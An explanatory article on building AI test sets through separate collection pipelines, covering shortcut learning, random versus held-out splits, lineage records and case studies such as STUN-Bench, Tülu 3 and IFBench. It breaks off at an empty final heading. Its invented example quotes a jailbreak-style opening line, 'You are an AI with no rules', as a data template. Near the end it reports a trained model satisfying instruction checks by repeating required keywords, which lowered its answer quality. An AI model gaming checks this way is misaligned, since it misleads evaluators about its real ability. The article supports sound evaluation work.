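# Building test sets for AI systems through a separate collection pipeline: prompts, annotators and task framing

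## Why a random test split shares the habits of its training data

Developers measure an AI system by running it on a test set, a collection of inputs that were not used to train it, each with a known right answer or a scoring rule. Usually the team gathers one large collection, shuffles it, trains on most of it and keeps the rest for the test. Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that machine learning relies on this "one simple trick". The practice owes much of its standing to DARPA, the US defence research agency. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that DARPA adopted public training data and unseen test data in the late 1980s to find out whether the projects it funded were making progress. A team can instead build its test set separately, using different sources, different people and a different framing of the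 task. This costs more, but a small invented example shows why it can be worth the money.

Suppose a company wants a classifier that flags harmful requests to its chatbot. For harmful examples, an engineer writes one opening line, "You are an AI with no rules. Answer in full:", and pastes 10,000 different harmful requests after it. For harmless examples, the engineer takes 10,000 messages from the company's office email. The engineer shuffles the 20,000 texts and sets 2,000 aside as a test. Suppose the classifier learns only to flag any text that contains "an AI with no rules". Three emails in the test set quote that line because the IT department once warned staff about it. The classifier gets those three wrong and the other 1,997 right, for a score of 99.85%.

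The classifier has learned nothing about harm. It labels a plain request for nerve-gas instructions harmless, and it labels a question about the capital of Peru harmful if the template's opening line comes first. Suppose a second team, which has never seen the template, asks strangers to write 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless questions for a chatbot. The classifier labels all 2,000 harmless and scores 50%, no better than a program that answers "harmless" every time. No test text had leaked into the training data.

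This example exaggerates only slightly. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) built a benchmark of malicious and harmless prompts from 18 public datasets. One dataset contained only malicious prompts, all with the same system prompt, and another contained only harmless office email from Enron. A classifier's score fell from 0.997 to 0.912, where 0.5 is guessing, when whole datasets were kept out of training.

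Here, an *item* is one training or test case, consisting of an input and its label, reference answer or grading rule. The *collection pipeline* is everything that turns an idea of a task into items, from the choice of sources to the program that scores the answers. A *random split* is a test set of items chosen at random from the same collection as the training data. A *held-out population* is a set of test items from a collection pipeline that did not produce the training data, such as the second team's 2,000 requests.

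The *construct* is the ability or behaviour that the test's builders want to measure, here the recognition of harmful requests. A *shortcut* is a feature, such as the opening line, that predicts the label within one collection but not in the task in general. The *pipeline gap* is the score on a random split minus the score on a held-out population meant to measure the same construct. In the invented case it is 99.85 minus 50, or 49.85 percentage points. The construct must be the same because, if the strangers had written in Finnish, some of those points would reflect how well the classifier handles Finnish.

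### The stages of a collection pipeline

A pipeline has up to eight stages, roughly in the order below. Few projects have all of them (a scrape of forum posts has no template), and some run a stage twice. Each stage can leave patterns in the text or the label that a model can learn.

1. The source is where the raw material comes from: an archive, a website, a hospital, a list of seed questions. It leaves topics, dates and marks of origin. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, recount the case of a pneumonia detector that had learned to tell which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Together with each hospital's pneumonia rate, that was enough for a reasonably good prediction. A source item (one sentence, seed, document or entity) may also yield several items, which then resemble one another.

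2. A template is a fixed frame with slots to fill. It leaves the same wording around changing content. *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes a collection of template-based questions whose random split had put questions from the same template into both training and test.

3. The item writer is the person or model that composes the text. Writers leave vocabulary, sentence length and pet phrases, enough for a model to recognise many of the most prolific ones, as Geva, Goldberg and Berant found in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019); *Cascading Biases* (2022) traces a similar inheritance from writers' time-saving habits.

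4. Instructions tell the writer what to produce. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, gives an example from collections in which workers read a sentence and had to write another that contradicts it. The easy way to do this is to insert "not", so "not" came to predict the label "contradiction". As a general rule that is false: "the man is not sleeping" follows from "the man is awake".

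5. A filter throws items out, perhaps because they are too long, too easy or in dispute. It changes the mix that remains. The team behind *Handwritten Text Recognition from Crowdsourced Annotations* (2023) kept for its test set only those lines on which annotators agreed perfectly. This favoured short lines in legible handwriting, and the model made fewer errors on the test lines than on the lines it had trained on.

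6. The labeller assigns the label or preference by which an item counts as right or wrong. Whatever the labeller contributes sits in the label, so nobody will find it by reading the prompts alone. If labellers mark every mention of a knife as harmful, a model that flags questions about filleting fish gets full marks for it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) treats labelling as a measurement system in its own right, which needs an audit like any other.

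7. Format covers markup, spacing, the order of answer options, the cropping of images. Its traces can be very small. *Cold Case* (2019), a reconstruction of how the MNIST collection of handwritten digits came about, notes that the average MNIST digit sits half a pixel off centre. Models that train on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test set.

8. The grader is the program or model that scores a system's answer. A grader that searches for "I can't help" will credit refusals in those words and miss the others. Graders that are themselves language models depend on their own prompts: Fomin had one model judge the same texts under four different prompts, and the share of hidden attacks that it flagged ran from 11% to 93%.

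These traces become shortcuts only when they correlate with the label. If the engineer had also pasted the opening line in front of 10,000 harmless questions, the line would have predicted nothing, and the classifier would have had to rely on later words in the sentence. The most dangerous design is therefore the one in the invented case, where each label has its own pipeline, because any mark of origin, from any stage, then predicts the label.

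### What a random split guarantees

A test score is an average, and a random split makes it a good estimate of a particular quantity. Take a model f, a test set of n items (xᵢ, yᵢ), and a loss ℓ that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The observed error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The developer wants to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the model's average error on items (X, Y) drawn at random from some fixed distribution. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the error observed on the test set can be used in place of the expected error. The test items must be independent of the model, which among other things rules out training on them; they must be drawn independently from one distribution; and there must be enough of them.

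If the collection consists of independent draws, a random split meets these conditions with little effort, and the guarantee holds. Three errors in 2,000 items give an observed error rate of 0.15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03% to 0.44%. If the engineer made another batch from the same template and email archive, the classifier would very probably do about as well on it.

The distribution of (X, Y) is the output of that one pipeline, and the formula has no term for harmful requests in general. Adding another 20,000 test items from the same pipeline would narrow the interval around a figure near 0.15% but would not bring that figure closer to the 50% error on the strangers' requests.

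Shuffling makes the estimate good, but it also carries shortcuts from the training portion into the test portion. Linzen points out that any correlation in the training portion will hold approximately in the test portion, because chance alone decides which items go where. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a classifier used to distinguish two halves of one set of training prompts scored 0.503, where 0.5 is chance. A model that relies on a shortcut can therefore get the same test score as a model that has learned the construct.

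Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy set of pictures of stars and moons. The pictures could be sorted by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position, since each kind always appeared in the same corners. All three rules fit both the training pictures and a random test split. Only pictures made by a different process, with the sizes or positions scrambled, can show which rule a model has learned.

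The guarantee is often even weaker, because the items in the collection are not independent draws. Pages of one bank statement resemble each other, and so do ten questions about one paragraph. If a random split assigns such items individually, nearly every test item will have a relative in training. The score then estimates performance on more items from the same statements or paragraphs, and the system may do worse on new statements, even from the same bank. *ReLaG* (2026) measured this effect on synthetic data about peptides (short protein chains), where the true production score was available. Under a random split, 98.4% of test samples had a close relative in training, and the correlation between prediction and truth was 0.86, compared with 0.74 in simulated production.

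A random split is still the right choice for some purposes. It catches a model that has only memorised its training items, and it gives a fair comparison between two learning methods on the same data. It also suits a system that will receive items from the same pipeline once deployed, such as forms filled in by the same clerks and read by the same scanner, because the developer needs to know how well the system performs on that pipeline. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, makes the general point that the split determines which kind of generalisation an evaluation measures.

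Treating the score as a measure of the construct requires further argument and evidence, which psychologists discuss under the heading of construct validity. Past results suggest that this interpretation tends to overstate the model's ability. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared random splits with new samples from similar text sources on seven language tasks. The random split gave a more favorable estimate on every task, though by widely varying margins.

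### Item overlap and process overlap

Teams often defend a test set by calling its data "unseen", which can mean two things. It can mean that no test item, or close copy of one, appeared in the training data. If that is false, there is *item overlap*. It can also mean that no stage of the pipeline that produced the training items was also used to produce the test items. If that is false, there is *process overlap*. The random split in the invented case has no item overlap but complete process overlap.

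Teams usually deal with item overlap by removing duplicates. A program compares each test item with the training items and deletes those that match exactly or exceed a similarity threshold. This is worth doing, but it doesn't fix the engineer's collection. Each of the 10,000 harmful prompts contains a different request, so an exact comparison deletes nothing and the score stays at 99.85%. If the engineer loosens the threshold until the shared opening line counts as a match, every harmful test item duplicates something in training, and the program deletes them all. No threshold leaves the engineer with harmful requests that lack the template, because the pipeline never made any. Deleting items can't add variety that the pipeline did not produce, so somebody has to collect new data. Comparing texts also can't detect habits in the labels.

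*ABD* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles set in small artificial worlds, checks that each held-out world differs from every world in the prompt. It is also unusually explicit that the same generator made both, so the test measures generalisation when the distributions match, not under a shift.

Handwritten digits provide an older and neater comparison. The US standards institute NIST collected training digits from Census Bureau employees and, to make a hard test from a new population, collected test digits from 500 high-school students in Maryland. According to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025), the makers of MNIST later mixed both groups into both sets but kept each person's digits in only one set. Mixing made it easier to compare learning methods, because the results depended less on which group had supplied which set. But it also changed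 the test from whether a program could read an unfamiliar population to whether it could read new people from two familiar ones. A duplicate check would hardly detect this change, since *Cold Case* counts just three duplicate digits in the entire NIST collection.

Datasets collected by separate teams sometimes contain the same items, because popular questions and stock phrases turn up in many places. Fomin compared the datasets in the malicious-prompt benchmark with one another and found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets. All of these were harmless, such as common instructions and email headers, and Fomin expects that removing them would, if anything, widen the gap between the two scores. A test set built through a separate pipeline therefore still needs the duplicate check.

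A team with access to the training data can measure item overlap in an afternoon with a program that counts matches. Process overlap has to be checked stage by stage, mostly from records of who did what. It can also be partial. A team that holds out whole templates, as *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* proposes, removes the overlap at the template stage, but its training and test sets may still share the same seeds, filters and grader.

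## Deciding what the test set must be independent of

A separately built test set must still measure the same construct, so it can't differ from the training data in every respect. The builder has to choose which stages of the pipeline will differ, based on the claim that the score should support.

1. Write the claim as one sentence that names what will be new. "The classifier detects harmful requests" names nothing new. "The classifier detects harmful requests from people who did not write its training data" does.
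2. Write down what happened at each of the eight stages of the training pipeline, from source to grader.
3. Mark the stages that must differ. At each stage, ask whether a model could get test items right through a habit that it could not rely on in the situation the claim describes. The engineer's opening line is such a habit, because strangers won't type it.
4. Mark what must stay fixed so that the construct remains the same. This usually includes the language, the kind of input and the written rule for assigning labels.

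Mistakes at the fourth step are easy to miss. Suppose the training labels mark every question about picking locks as harmful, but the new labellers mark these questions as harmless when they come from tenants who have locked themselves out. The classifier then loses points for following the rule it learned, and the lower score looks like a failure to generalise.

The table applies the steps to four common claims.

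| Claim: the system works on… | Keep out of the training data | Keep the same | A test that would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| new items from a known pipeline | the test items and everything else derived from their source items | all eight stages | a random split that keeps each source item whole |
| new writers | everything the test writers wrote, and any template or sample text they worked from | topics, language, label rule, format | new people doing the same task |
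| new sources | every item from the test source, including copies in other collections | kinds of request, language, label rule | a source that the training data never drew on |
| new kinds of request | every labelled item of that kind, whoever wrote it | label rule, language and, if possible, writers and format | a category that the training data lacks |

A test set can meet a lower row of the table without meeting the rows above it. If the engineer writes test requests about a harm that the training data never covered, the kind of request is new, but it still comes from the same writer, who may also reuse the old opening line. To support a claim about new writers who make new kinds of request, the test set must differ from the training data in both writer and kind of request.

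Existing benchmarks often fail this exercise or are too poorly documented for it. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), Swelam, Küken and colleagues audited the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, the standard collection for testing programs that classify time series such as heartbeats or power readings. For each dataset, they named the "relevant new case" (new people, say, or new appliances) and checked whether the split kept it out of training. They could confirm this for only seven. In 41 datasets, the training and test sets shared a source or contained identical series, and for 65 the records were too thin to tell. The other 15 held successive periods of one process or computer-generated data, which need a different check. Language-model agents drafted the audit, and the researchers settled disputed verdicts. In some cases the auditors had to infer the relevant new case because nobody had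 written down the claim.

### Choosing the unit

The builder must next choose the unit, which is whatever goes as a whole into either training or the test. The choice depends on the claim being tested, as one of the UCR datasets shows. The original study recorded the airway pressure of pigs to see whether it could reveal bleeding, but the archive uses the same recordings for identifying which of 52 pigs produced a trace. To test a bleeding detector, the builder must put all of a pig's recordings either in training or in the test. Testing pig identification instead requires every pig to appear in both, with fresh recordings for the test, because a program can't identify a pig that wasn't in its training data.

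For the harmful-request classifier, the possible units are:

- The text. This rules out repeats and nothing else.
- The source item. If a writer turned one idea, such as breaking into a parked car, into 20 requests, all 20 stay together.
- The template. Every request with the same opening line stays together.
- The entity, meaning a thing that the requests are about, such as a particular poison.
- The person. Everything that one writer wrote stays together.
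- The whole collection, with its sources, writers and filters.

These units don't nest neatly, so holding out one that sounds large can leave a smaller one in both the training and test data. The held-out unit should include whatever carries the label. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026), a single-author preprint without peer review, describes a clear case of this failure. The project set out to sort patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, by urgency. A generator took a phrase that described symptoms and added greetings, time expressions and closing lines, turning one phrase into hundreds of rows with the same label. In the first version of the data, one of the splits held out "families" of rows, so that no family appeared in both training and test. No test row appeared word for word in training either. But the same phrase could occur in several families, and all 114,321 test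 rows contained a symptom phrase that was also in training.

The split's log had recorded this overlap as 100% from the start, but people had read only the two fields that showed zero. Bayizere gives no model score for this split, so we can't tell how much the overlap would have raised accuracy.

Making the phrase the unit did not fully solve the problem, because many concepts had two phrases, one for a patient and one for a relative speaking for the patient. For fever with a rash, the two phrases share no opening characters, and their word overlap is 0.40, far below the project filter's near-duplicate threshold of 0.85. By Bayizere's count, which can't be reproduced with the released code, 60 of 61 such concepts had their two phrases in separate groups, so a split could put one in training and the other in the test. No comparison of the texts would have found these pairs, and the project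 could join them only because its authoring records listed the concept behind each phrase.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, had a similar problem with templates. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems whose 250 templates all derive from 100 original questions, at up to three levels of difficulty. To predict from one part of the data how much scores would vary on another, Qiu first divided the templates separately within each level. No template appeared in both parts, but many original questions did. The first part drew on roughly 35 of them, and between 28 and 37, depending on the random division, also appeared in the second part at another level. When Qiu divided the data by original question instead, the main prediction barely changed, but a second one, about the chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts, got worse. Dividing by the wrong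 unit may or may not distort a result, and a team can find out only by repeating the analysis with the right one.

Larger units leave fewer independent test cases and so a smaller effective sample size. They can also be larger than necessary. Bayizere notes that the argument for counting phrases and ignoring their wrappers fails when the wrappers change the content, or when the wording itself determines the label, as in a test of formal versus informal style.

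### STUN-Bench: tools that were not unseen

The most detailed case concerns entities. An AI agent that can call thousands of web services, or "tools", usually relies on a retriever, a program that picks a few candidate tools for each request. Developers train retrievers on ToolBench, a large pool of requests, each labelled with the tools that can serve it, and often test them on a related benchmark, StableToolBench. Some of StableToolBench's test groups supposedly contain only "unseen" tools.

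In the preprint *STUN-Bench*, Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta (November 2026) found that, ignoring capitals and spacing, all 729 test requests appeared word for word in the pool. They removed these matches and close paraphrases, 1,916 items in total, which eliminated most of the item overlap. But the pool still held other labelled requests for each of the 172 correct tools in two of the "unseen" groups. A simple classifier that uses only the words in a request, trained on 25,000 of the remaining items, chose a correct tool for 81.7% of the test requests. It did just as well on the "unseen" groups, even though such a classifier can only choose tools that appear as labels in its training data.

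The researchers then built a version of the pool without the 172 tools. To measure the effect of exposure to these tools, they trained the same retriever once with items about them and once without, using 87,599 items and 1,051 updates each time. They scored recall@5, the share of requests for which a correct tool appears among the first five candidates. Recall on the held-out tools was 92.9% with exposure and 87.3% without, a difference of 5.6 points (95% interval 3.2 to 8.2). On an unrelated collection, the two retrievers scored within half a point of each other, which suggests that exposure taught the retriever about particular tools without improving its general skill.

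The effect can be much larger. When the researchers retrained ToolBench's retriever without the held-out tools, its recall@5 fell from 69.6% to 33.0% on one "unseen" group and from 77.7% to 30.7% on the other. Randomly cutting the training data to about the same size caused no such fall. All the retrained versions scored far below the retriever ToolBench released, and the researchers did not find out why, so these figures don't correct any published result.

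Holding out the tools also reversed a conclusion about pooled experience. Several organisations can pool records of the requests their agents have handled, and a retriever can search these records along with the tool descriptions. In a simulation with five organisations, pooling seemed to help when every test tool had labels in the pool. The system picked a correct tool for 58.7% of requests, against 52.8% with descriptions alone. When the pool excluded the 172 held-out tools, accuracy was only 42.2%, against the same 52.8%. On the 309 requests that needed only held-out tools, it fell from 53.4% to 27.8%. A new request resembles old requests more than it resembles a tool description, so tools with a history pushed new tools off the list of candidates. This could not happen in the first test because none of its tools were new.

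The missing tools may not explain the whole reversal. In a single run with a stricter paraphrase filter, pooled experience scored 48.0% and descriptions 52.8%, even though every test tool still had labels. Part of the apparent benefit of pooled experience had probably come from near-copies of the test requests. The loss also depends on the retriever. With a retriever that the researchers had trained for the task on the reduced pool, the loss was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

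The researchers used two rules to remove a tool from the pool. The label rule deleted every item that gave a held-out tool as a correct answer, 20,289 in all. The mention rule deleted another 83,114 items in which a held-out tool's name appeared anywhere, including in the attached descriptions. When the system searched pooled experience and descriptions together, recall@5 on the held-out tools was 33.3% under both rules and 32.1% under the label rule alone. Under the mention rule alone it was 77.5%, because the pool still contained labelled requests for the test tools. Adding the mention rule to the label rule therefore removed more than two fifths of the pool but changed recall by only about one percentage point. For a builder with little data to spare, the first items to remove are those that tie the held-out unit to its label.

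Two outside annotators checked 50 of the 309 labels. They found one wrong and 23 incomplete, usually because the tool covered only part of the request, but dropping those 24 requests hardly changed the loss. Chakraborty and colleagues use "unseen" to mean absent from the pool and from the retriever's training on that pool, and make no claim about what was in the underlying models' pretraining data.

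### Drawing up a lineage record

A team that avoided ToolBench might still have trained on its test requests. ToolRet-train, a later training corpus for retrievers, uses material from ToolBench and contains 532 of the 729 test requests verbatim. It has no field for the source of each row. *OpenDataArena* (2025) points out that most new open datasets for the later stages of training language models also rework older ones.

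A lineage record lists the earlier data, models, people and templates from which a collection descends. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used language models to compile such records from public documentation, and their format also works for a single team. Each entry lists a parent, how the child derives from it (copied, paraphrased, filtered), the evidence for the link and the degree of confidence. The compiler then does the same for each parent until no parents remain. Starting from 83 popular datasets, Li and colleagues reached 430 datasets with 971 links. One of them, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95% of the problems in the mathematics benchmark Omni-Math. Its makers had never added the benchmark themselves; the problems came in through datasets it descended from.

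To find common ancestors, the builder records the sources of the training data and of the test set, traces each back to its origins and compares the two lists. Suppose the engineer's 10,000 harmful requests came from a language model. The second team's writers have never heard of the engineer, but they take ideas from a list of dangerous questions on a public forum, and somebody made that list with the same model. The two collections have no parent in common, but the model is a parent of the training data and a grandparent of the test set.

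The two collections should share some ancestors, such as the written definition of harm, because step four fixed it. The builder checks each shared ancestor against the marks from steps three and four. If the collections share an ancestor at a stage that must differ, the builder either runs a new collection or narrows the claim.

The record should also cover the system's hand-written parts. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) evaluated an agent that answers questions about company data using a list of synonyms that its developers wrote. Five phrases on the list did not appear in the development or validation questions but matched all 16 ambiguous tasks in the test set, so somebody must have taken them from the test set. The team deleted the phrases before running any model on the test tasks, but still declined to call the test set clean.

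The record should show where information is missing. The UCR auditors labelled each entry as based on a passage in a source, a computation on the data, or their own inference, and never counted "unclear" as a pass. Marking gaps matters most for public data, where the absence of a recorded link may only mean that nobody documented one.

### Re-splitting an existing collection

A team that lacks the money or time to collect new data can instead divide its existing collection again so that the two parts differ in some chosen way. If it has a record of each item's date, writer or website, it can split on that. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* lists chronological splits among the remedies researchers have proposed. A split by writer can support a claim about new writers if the writers did not share templates or examples.

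Without such records, a team can use a model to form the groups. In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) did this with two hate speech datasets. They trained a language model on the task and clustered the posts by the model's internal representations. They then assigned whole clusters to the training or test set, keeping about 10% of the posts for testing and the same mix of labels in both sets. In the harder of their two versions, the test set starts with the cluster farthest from all the others and expands to nearby clusters.

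On posts from Reddit, four models had F1 scores (which penalise both missed hate and false alarms) of about 82 under a random split, but most results were between 0 and 25 under the harsher split. On the second collection, with posts from Twitter and Gab, scores fell from between 60 and 66 to the level of random guessing or below. A split made with one model's clusters was also hard for other models.

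These figures show that a random split hid large weaknesses, but they don't estimate performance on a new population, because the method looks for difficult splits. Züfle and colleagues describe the result as close to a worst case. They also found no single visible property, such as topic or length, that explained the difficulty, so a builder can't easily say which claim in the table a good score would support.

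A re-split also leaves most of the pipeline shared. The Twitter and Gab collection contains only posts that matched a list of hateful keywords, so hateful posts without those words are missing from both halves however a team splits the data. Both halves also share the labelling instructions and any errors these produced. Re-splitting suits early development, when a team wants to find weaknesses quickly, and claims about a recorded property such as date. It can't support claims about sources, filters or label rules that the collection never varied.

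### A design sheet for the harmful-request classifier

The team should write its decisions on one page before it collects anything. The sheet below is an example for the harmful-request classifier, with invented entries. Replacing the office email does not change the construct, because the claim is about messages people type to a chatbot.

| Entry | Training collection | Test collection | Decision |
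|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | – | The classifier separates harmful from harmless English requests typed to the chatbot by people who had no part in its training data | Fixed before collection |
| Outside the claim | – | Other languages; harms that the company's policy does not cover | No score reported |
| Unit | Single text | Writer, with everything that person wrote | Must differ |
| Source | List of harmful requests; office email | New requests for both labels | Must differ |
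| Template | One opening line on all harmful items | None | Must differ |
| Item writer | Authors of the list; office staff | 100 people outside the company, each writing 10 harmful and 10 harmless requests | Must differ |
| Instructions | None on record | One sheet for both labels, with no examples from the training data | Must differ |
| Filter | None | Remove blanks and copies of training items; log every removal | May differ |
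| Labeller | The engineer, by batch | Two people who apply the written policy | People differ; policy fixed |
| Format | Plain text | Plain text | Fixed |
| Grader | Compares the classifier's flag with the label | The same program | Fixed |
| Lineage | Trace the list of harmful requests to its origin | Trace everything that the writers consulted | Only the policy may be shared |
| If a separation fails | – | Drop every request from the affected writer, or narrow the claim | Decided before scoring |

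## Gathering or writing the test prompts by a separate route

The design sheet specifies new requests with both labels. The builder can take them from unreleased user logs, commission them from new writers, ask experts for them, collect newer material from the sources behind the training data, or generate them with a different model. Any of these routes can produce items that the classifier has never seen, but they differ in how much of the old pipeline they reuse.

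### Unreleased logs of real users

Taking test prompts from a private log of chatbot conversations changes both the source and the writers. The users have never seen the engineer's template, and they write because they want something, so their requests have the typos, pasted emails and missing context that the classifier will face in use. The text costs the company that runs the chatbot almost nothing, but the company still has to get permission, remove personal details and label each request as harmful or not, since the log doesn't include those labels.

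*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's test of whether a model obeys explicit demands about the form of its answer, such as a length limit. A language model extracts the demands in each request sampled from the company's own traffic. The pipeline then produces a small program to check each demand and keeps only the requests whose programs pass several quality checks. About a third of the requests pass, which left 1,000 prompts with roughly 1,800 checking programs. Many of the demands concern JSON, a data format that other software reads, and people inventing prompts might have missed how common such demands are.

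The discarded two thirds were also real requests, and probably not a random sample. No simple program can check a request like "make it sound less stiff", so the filter biases the test towards requests that are easy to check.

Logs are a poor source of rare items such as harmful requests. Using the current classifier to find them would fill the test set with requests it already detects. The company can instead label a large random sample of the log, or get harmful requests by another route. But if only the harmful requests come by that route, any sign of a request's origin will predict its label, as it did in the engineer's collection. If the training data came from an earlier month of the same log, the same heavy users may also have written part of both sets.

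### Commissioned writing and expert questions

Commissioning prompts lets the builder control the mix of harmful and harmless requests. On the design sheet, 100 people each write ten of each, so the same people write both kinds. At three minutes a request, the writing takes 100 hours, not counting recruiting, checking or labelling. But the writers have to imagine needs they don't have, and they take ideas from the instruction sheet, including any examples on it.

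Commissioned prompts may be less new than they look. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built HREF to test 11 kinds of task, such as summarising and rewriting. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ai2 hired people who professionally write instruction-tuning data, or training examples for language models, to produce the prompts and reference answers. The items were new to Ai2's models, but another developer may well have trained on text by the same writers.

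Experts can write problems from their own work, which changes both who writes the prompts and where they come from. GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, was written this way. Such questions usually still share their answer format and underlying textbook knowledge with the training data. Expert time is expensive, so these tests tend to be small. Experts also tend to aim for difficulty, so a low score may only mean that the new questions are harder than the old ones.

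An expensive test set can also lose its value quickly. Humanity's Last Exam was designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts, but frontier models gained 30 percentage points on it in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026).

### The unseen suite of Tülu 3

Ai2 used all three of these routes for Tülu 3, a family of language models it released in 2024 along with their training data. During development, the team chose data and settings that raised scores on one suite of tests. To find out how far these choices had overfitted to that suite, it assembled a second one covering the same skills, except safety, and did not look at its scores while developing the models.

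The second, unseen suite consisted mostly of public benchmarks by other makers. For mathematics, the team had used MATH, a set of competition problems, during development, and the unseen suite used DeepMind Mathematics. HREF and IFEval-OOD were new. IFEval-OOD is a counterpart to the popular benchmark IFEval, which has 25 kinds of checkable constraints on an answer, such as a maximum number of sentences. The team assembled 52 different constraints for IFEval-OOD, partly from ideas it requested from a group of researchers. It attached most of them to unreleased prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and annotators checked that each constraint suited its prompt.

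The team also changed the wording around the items. Many development tests included worked examples, laid out as earlier turns of a conversation. The unseen suite used short instructions closer to what a person would type, and the team refined these on older models, so Tülu 3's answers could not influence them. Such changes can move scores a great deal, so a fair comparison between the suites uses only the change in each score during training. The table gives scores after the first stage of training, in which the model imitates example answers, and after the later stages, which use preferences between answers and then rewards for verifiably correct ones.

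| Skill (development test / unseen test) | Small model (8B), development | Small model, unseen | Large model (70B), development | Large model, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU / GPQA) | 65.9 → 68.2 | 31.9 → 35.7 | 78.9 → 83.1 | 43.3 → 48.0 |
| Reasoning (BigBench-Hard / AGIEval) | 67.9 → 66.0 | 56.2 → 59.3 | 82.7 → 82.0 | 73.2 → 75.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH / DeepMind Mathematics) | 31.5 → 43.7 | 32.3 → 35.4 | 53.7 → 63.0 | 49.7 → 49.8 |
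| Coding (HumanEval / BigCodeBench) | 86.2 → 83.9 | 11.5 → 7.4 | 92.9 → 92.4 | 12.2 → 21.6 |
| Instruction following (IFEval / IFEval-OOD) | 72.8 → 82.4 | 17.6 → 24.3 | 82.1 → 83.2 | 26.8 → 27.8 |
| Average | 64.9 → 68.8 | 29.9 → 32.4 | 78.1 → 80.7 | 41.0 → 44.4 |

The gains transferred on average, but the coding results were mixed. After later training, the large model improved and the small one got worse, although the test has only 148 problems and the drop amounts to about six of them. Lambert and colleagues suggest a clearer result when they write that later training improved results on the harder unseen tests.

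The exception is mathematics, where the large model gained 9.3 points on MATH and 0.1 on DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues see this as a sign of some overfitting to MATH and suspect that the models had become used to its answer format. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The models also wrote LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, which doesn't require it, and this often disrupted their intermediate reasoning and caused the program that extracts the answers to fail. Where only the extraction failed, the score may understate the model's mathematical ability.

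The first-stage mathematics data did carry over. Without it, the small model scored 8 points lower on MATH and 9 points lower on DeepMind Mathematics. So the problem seems to have arisen in the later stages.

"Unseen" here applies only to the team's own decisions and training data. GPQA and the other benchmarks were publicly available, and Lambert and colleagues say they can't tell whether other developers had used them.

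### IFBench

Every model that Lambert and colleagues compared scored far lower on IFEval-OOD than on IFEval. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for example, scored 88.0 on IFEval and 34.5 on IFEval-OOD. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, an overlapping team, then developed the idea into a separate benchmark, IFBench, in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025).

1. They asked users of language models outside the author group what constraints they had tried, and wrote others themselves to cover basic skills such as counting and copying.
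2. They kept the constraints that a Python function could easily check.
3. They divided these into 58 for testing and 29 for training. The training set is called IFTrain.
4. They attached the test constraints to unreleased WildChat prompts, except for a few that came with a prompt of their own.
5. Annotators checked every pairing, since a constraint about code, for instance, makes no sense on a request for a summary.

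The result was 300 prompts. The team then trained several models by reinforcement learning, using the checking functions to compute the reward. The training prompts combined requests from the Tülu 3 training data with constraints from IFTrain and IFEval.

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after preference tuning | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
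| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base model | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |

The base models have no earlier scores because they lacked the chat format that the tests need. The paper's introduction reports that Tülu 3 8B rose from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench, but these figures come from three different models. The two starting scores belong to the finished Tülu 3, whereas the training started from the earlier version in the table, and 45.9 is the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The introduction also gives the Qwen base model's score as 54.7 instead of 53.7, and one of the results tables gives the Tülu score as 25.2 instead of 25.5.

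The training and test prompts still partly share a source, because the Tülu 3 data includes released WildChat conversations. More seriously, step 3 did not fully separate the training constraints from the test constraints. One constraint, which asks for a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence, appears in both lists in almost the same words. Others are closely related. For example, the training list asks for one palindrome and the test list asks for ten. Both lists also ask the model to copy a passage, marked by character positions in the training list and by word positions in the test list. The scores after training therefore overstate, by an unknown amount, how well these models follow constraints they weren't trained on, but the scores before training don't have this problem.

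Both benchmarks also miss problems in the rest of the answer, because their programs check only the constraint. The training that raised both scores lowered the Tülu model's result on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, the trained model answered a word problem about a flower shop by repeating the required keywords over and over.

### Overfitting or harder constraints?

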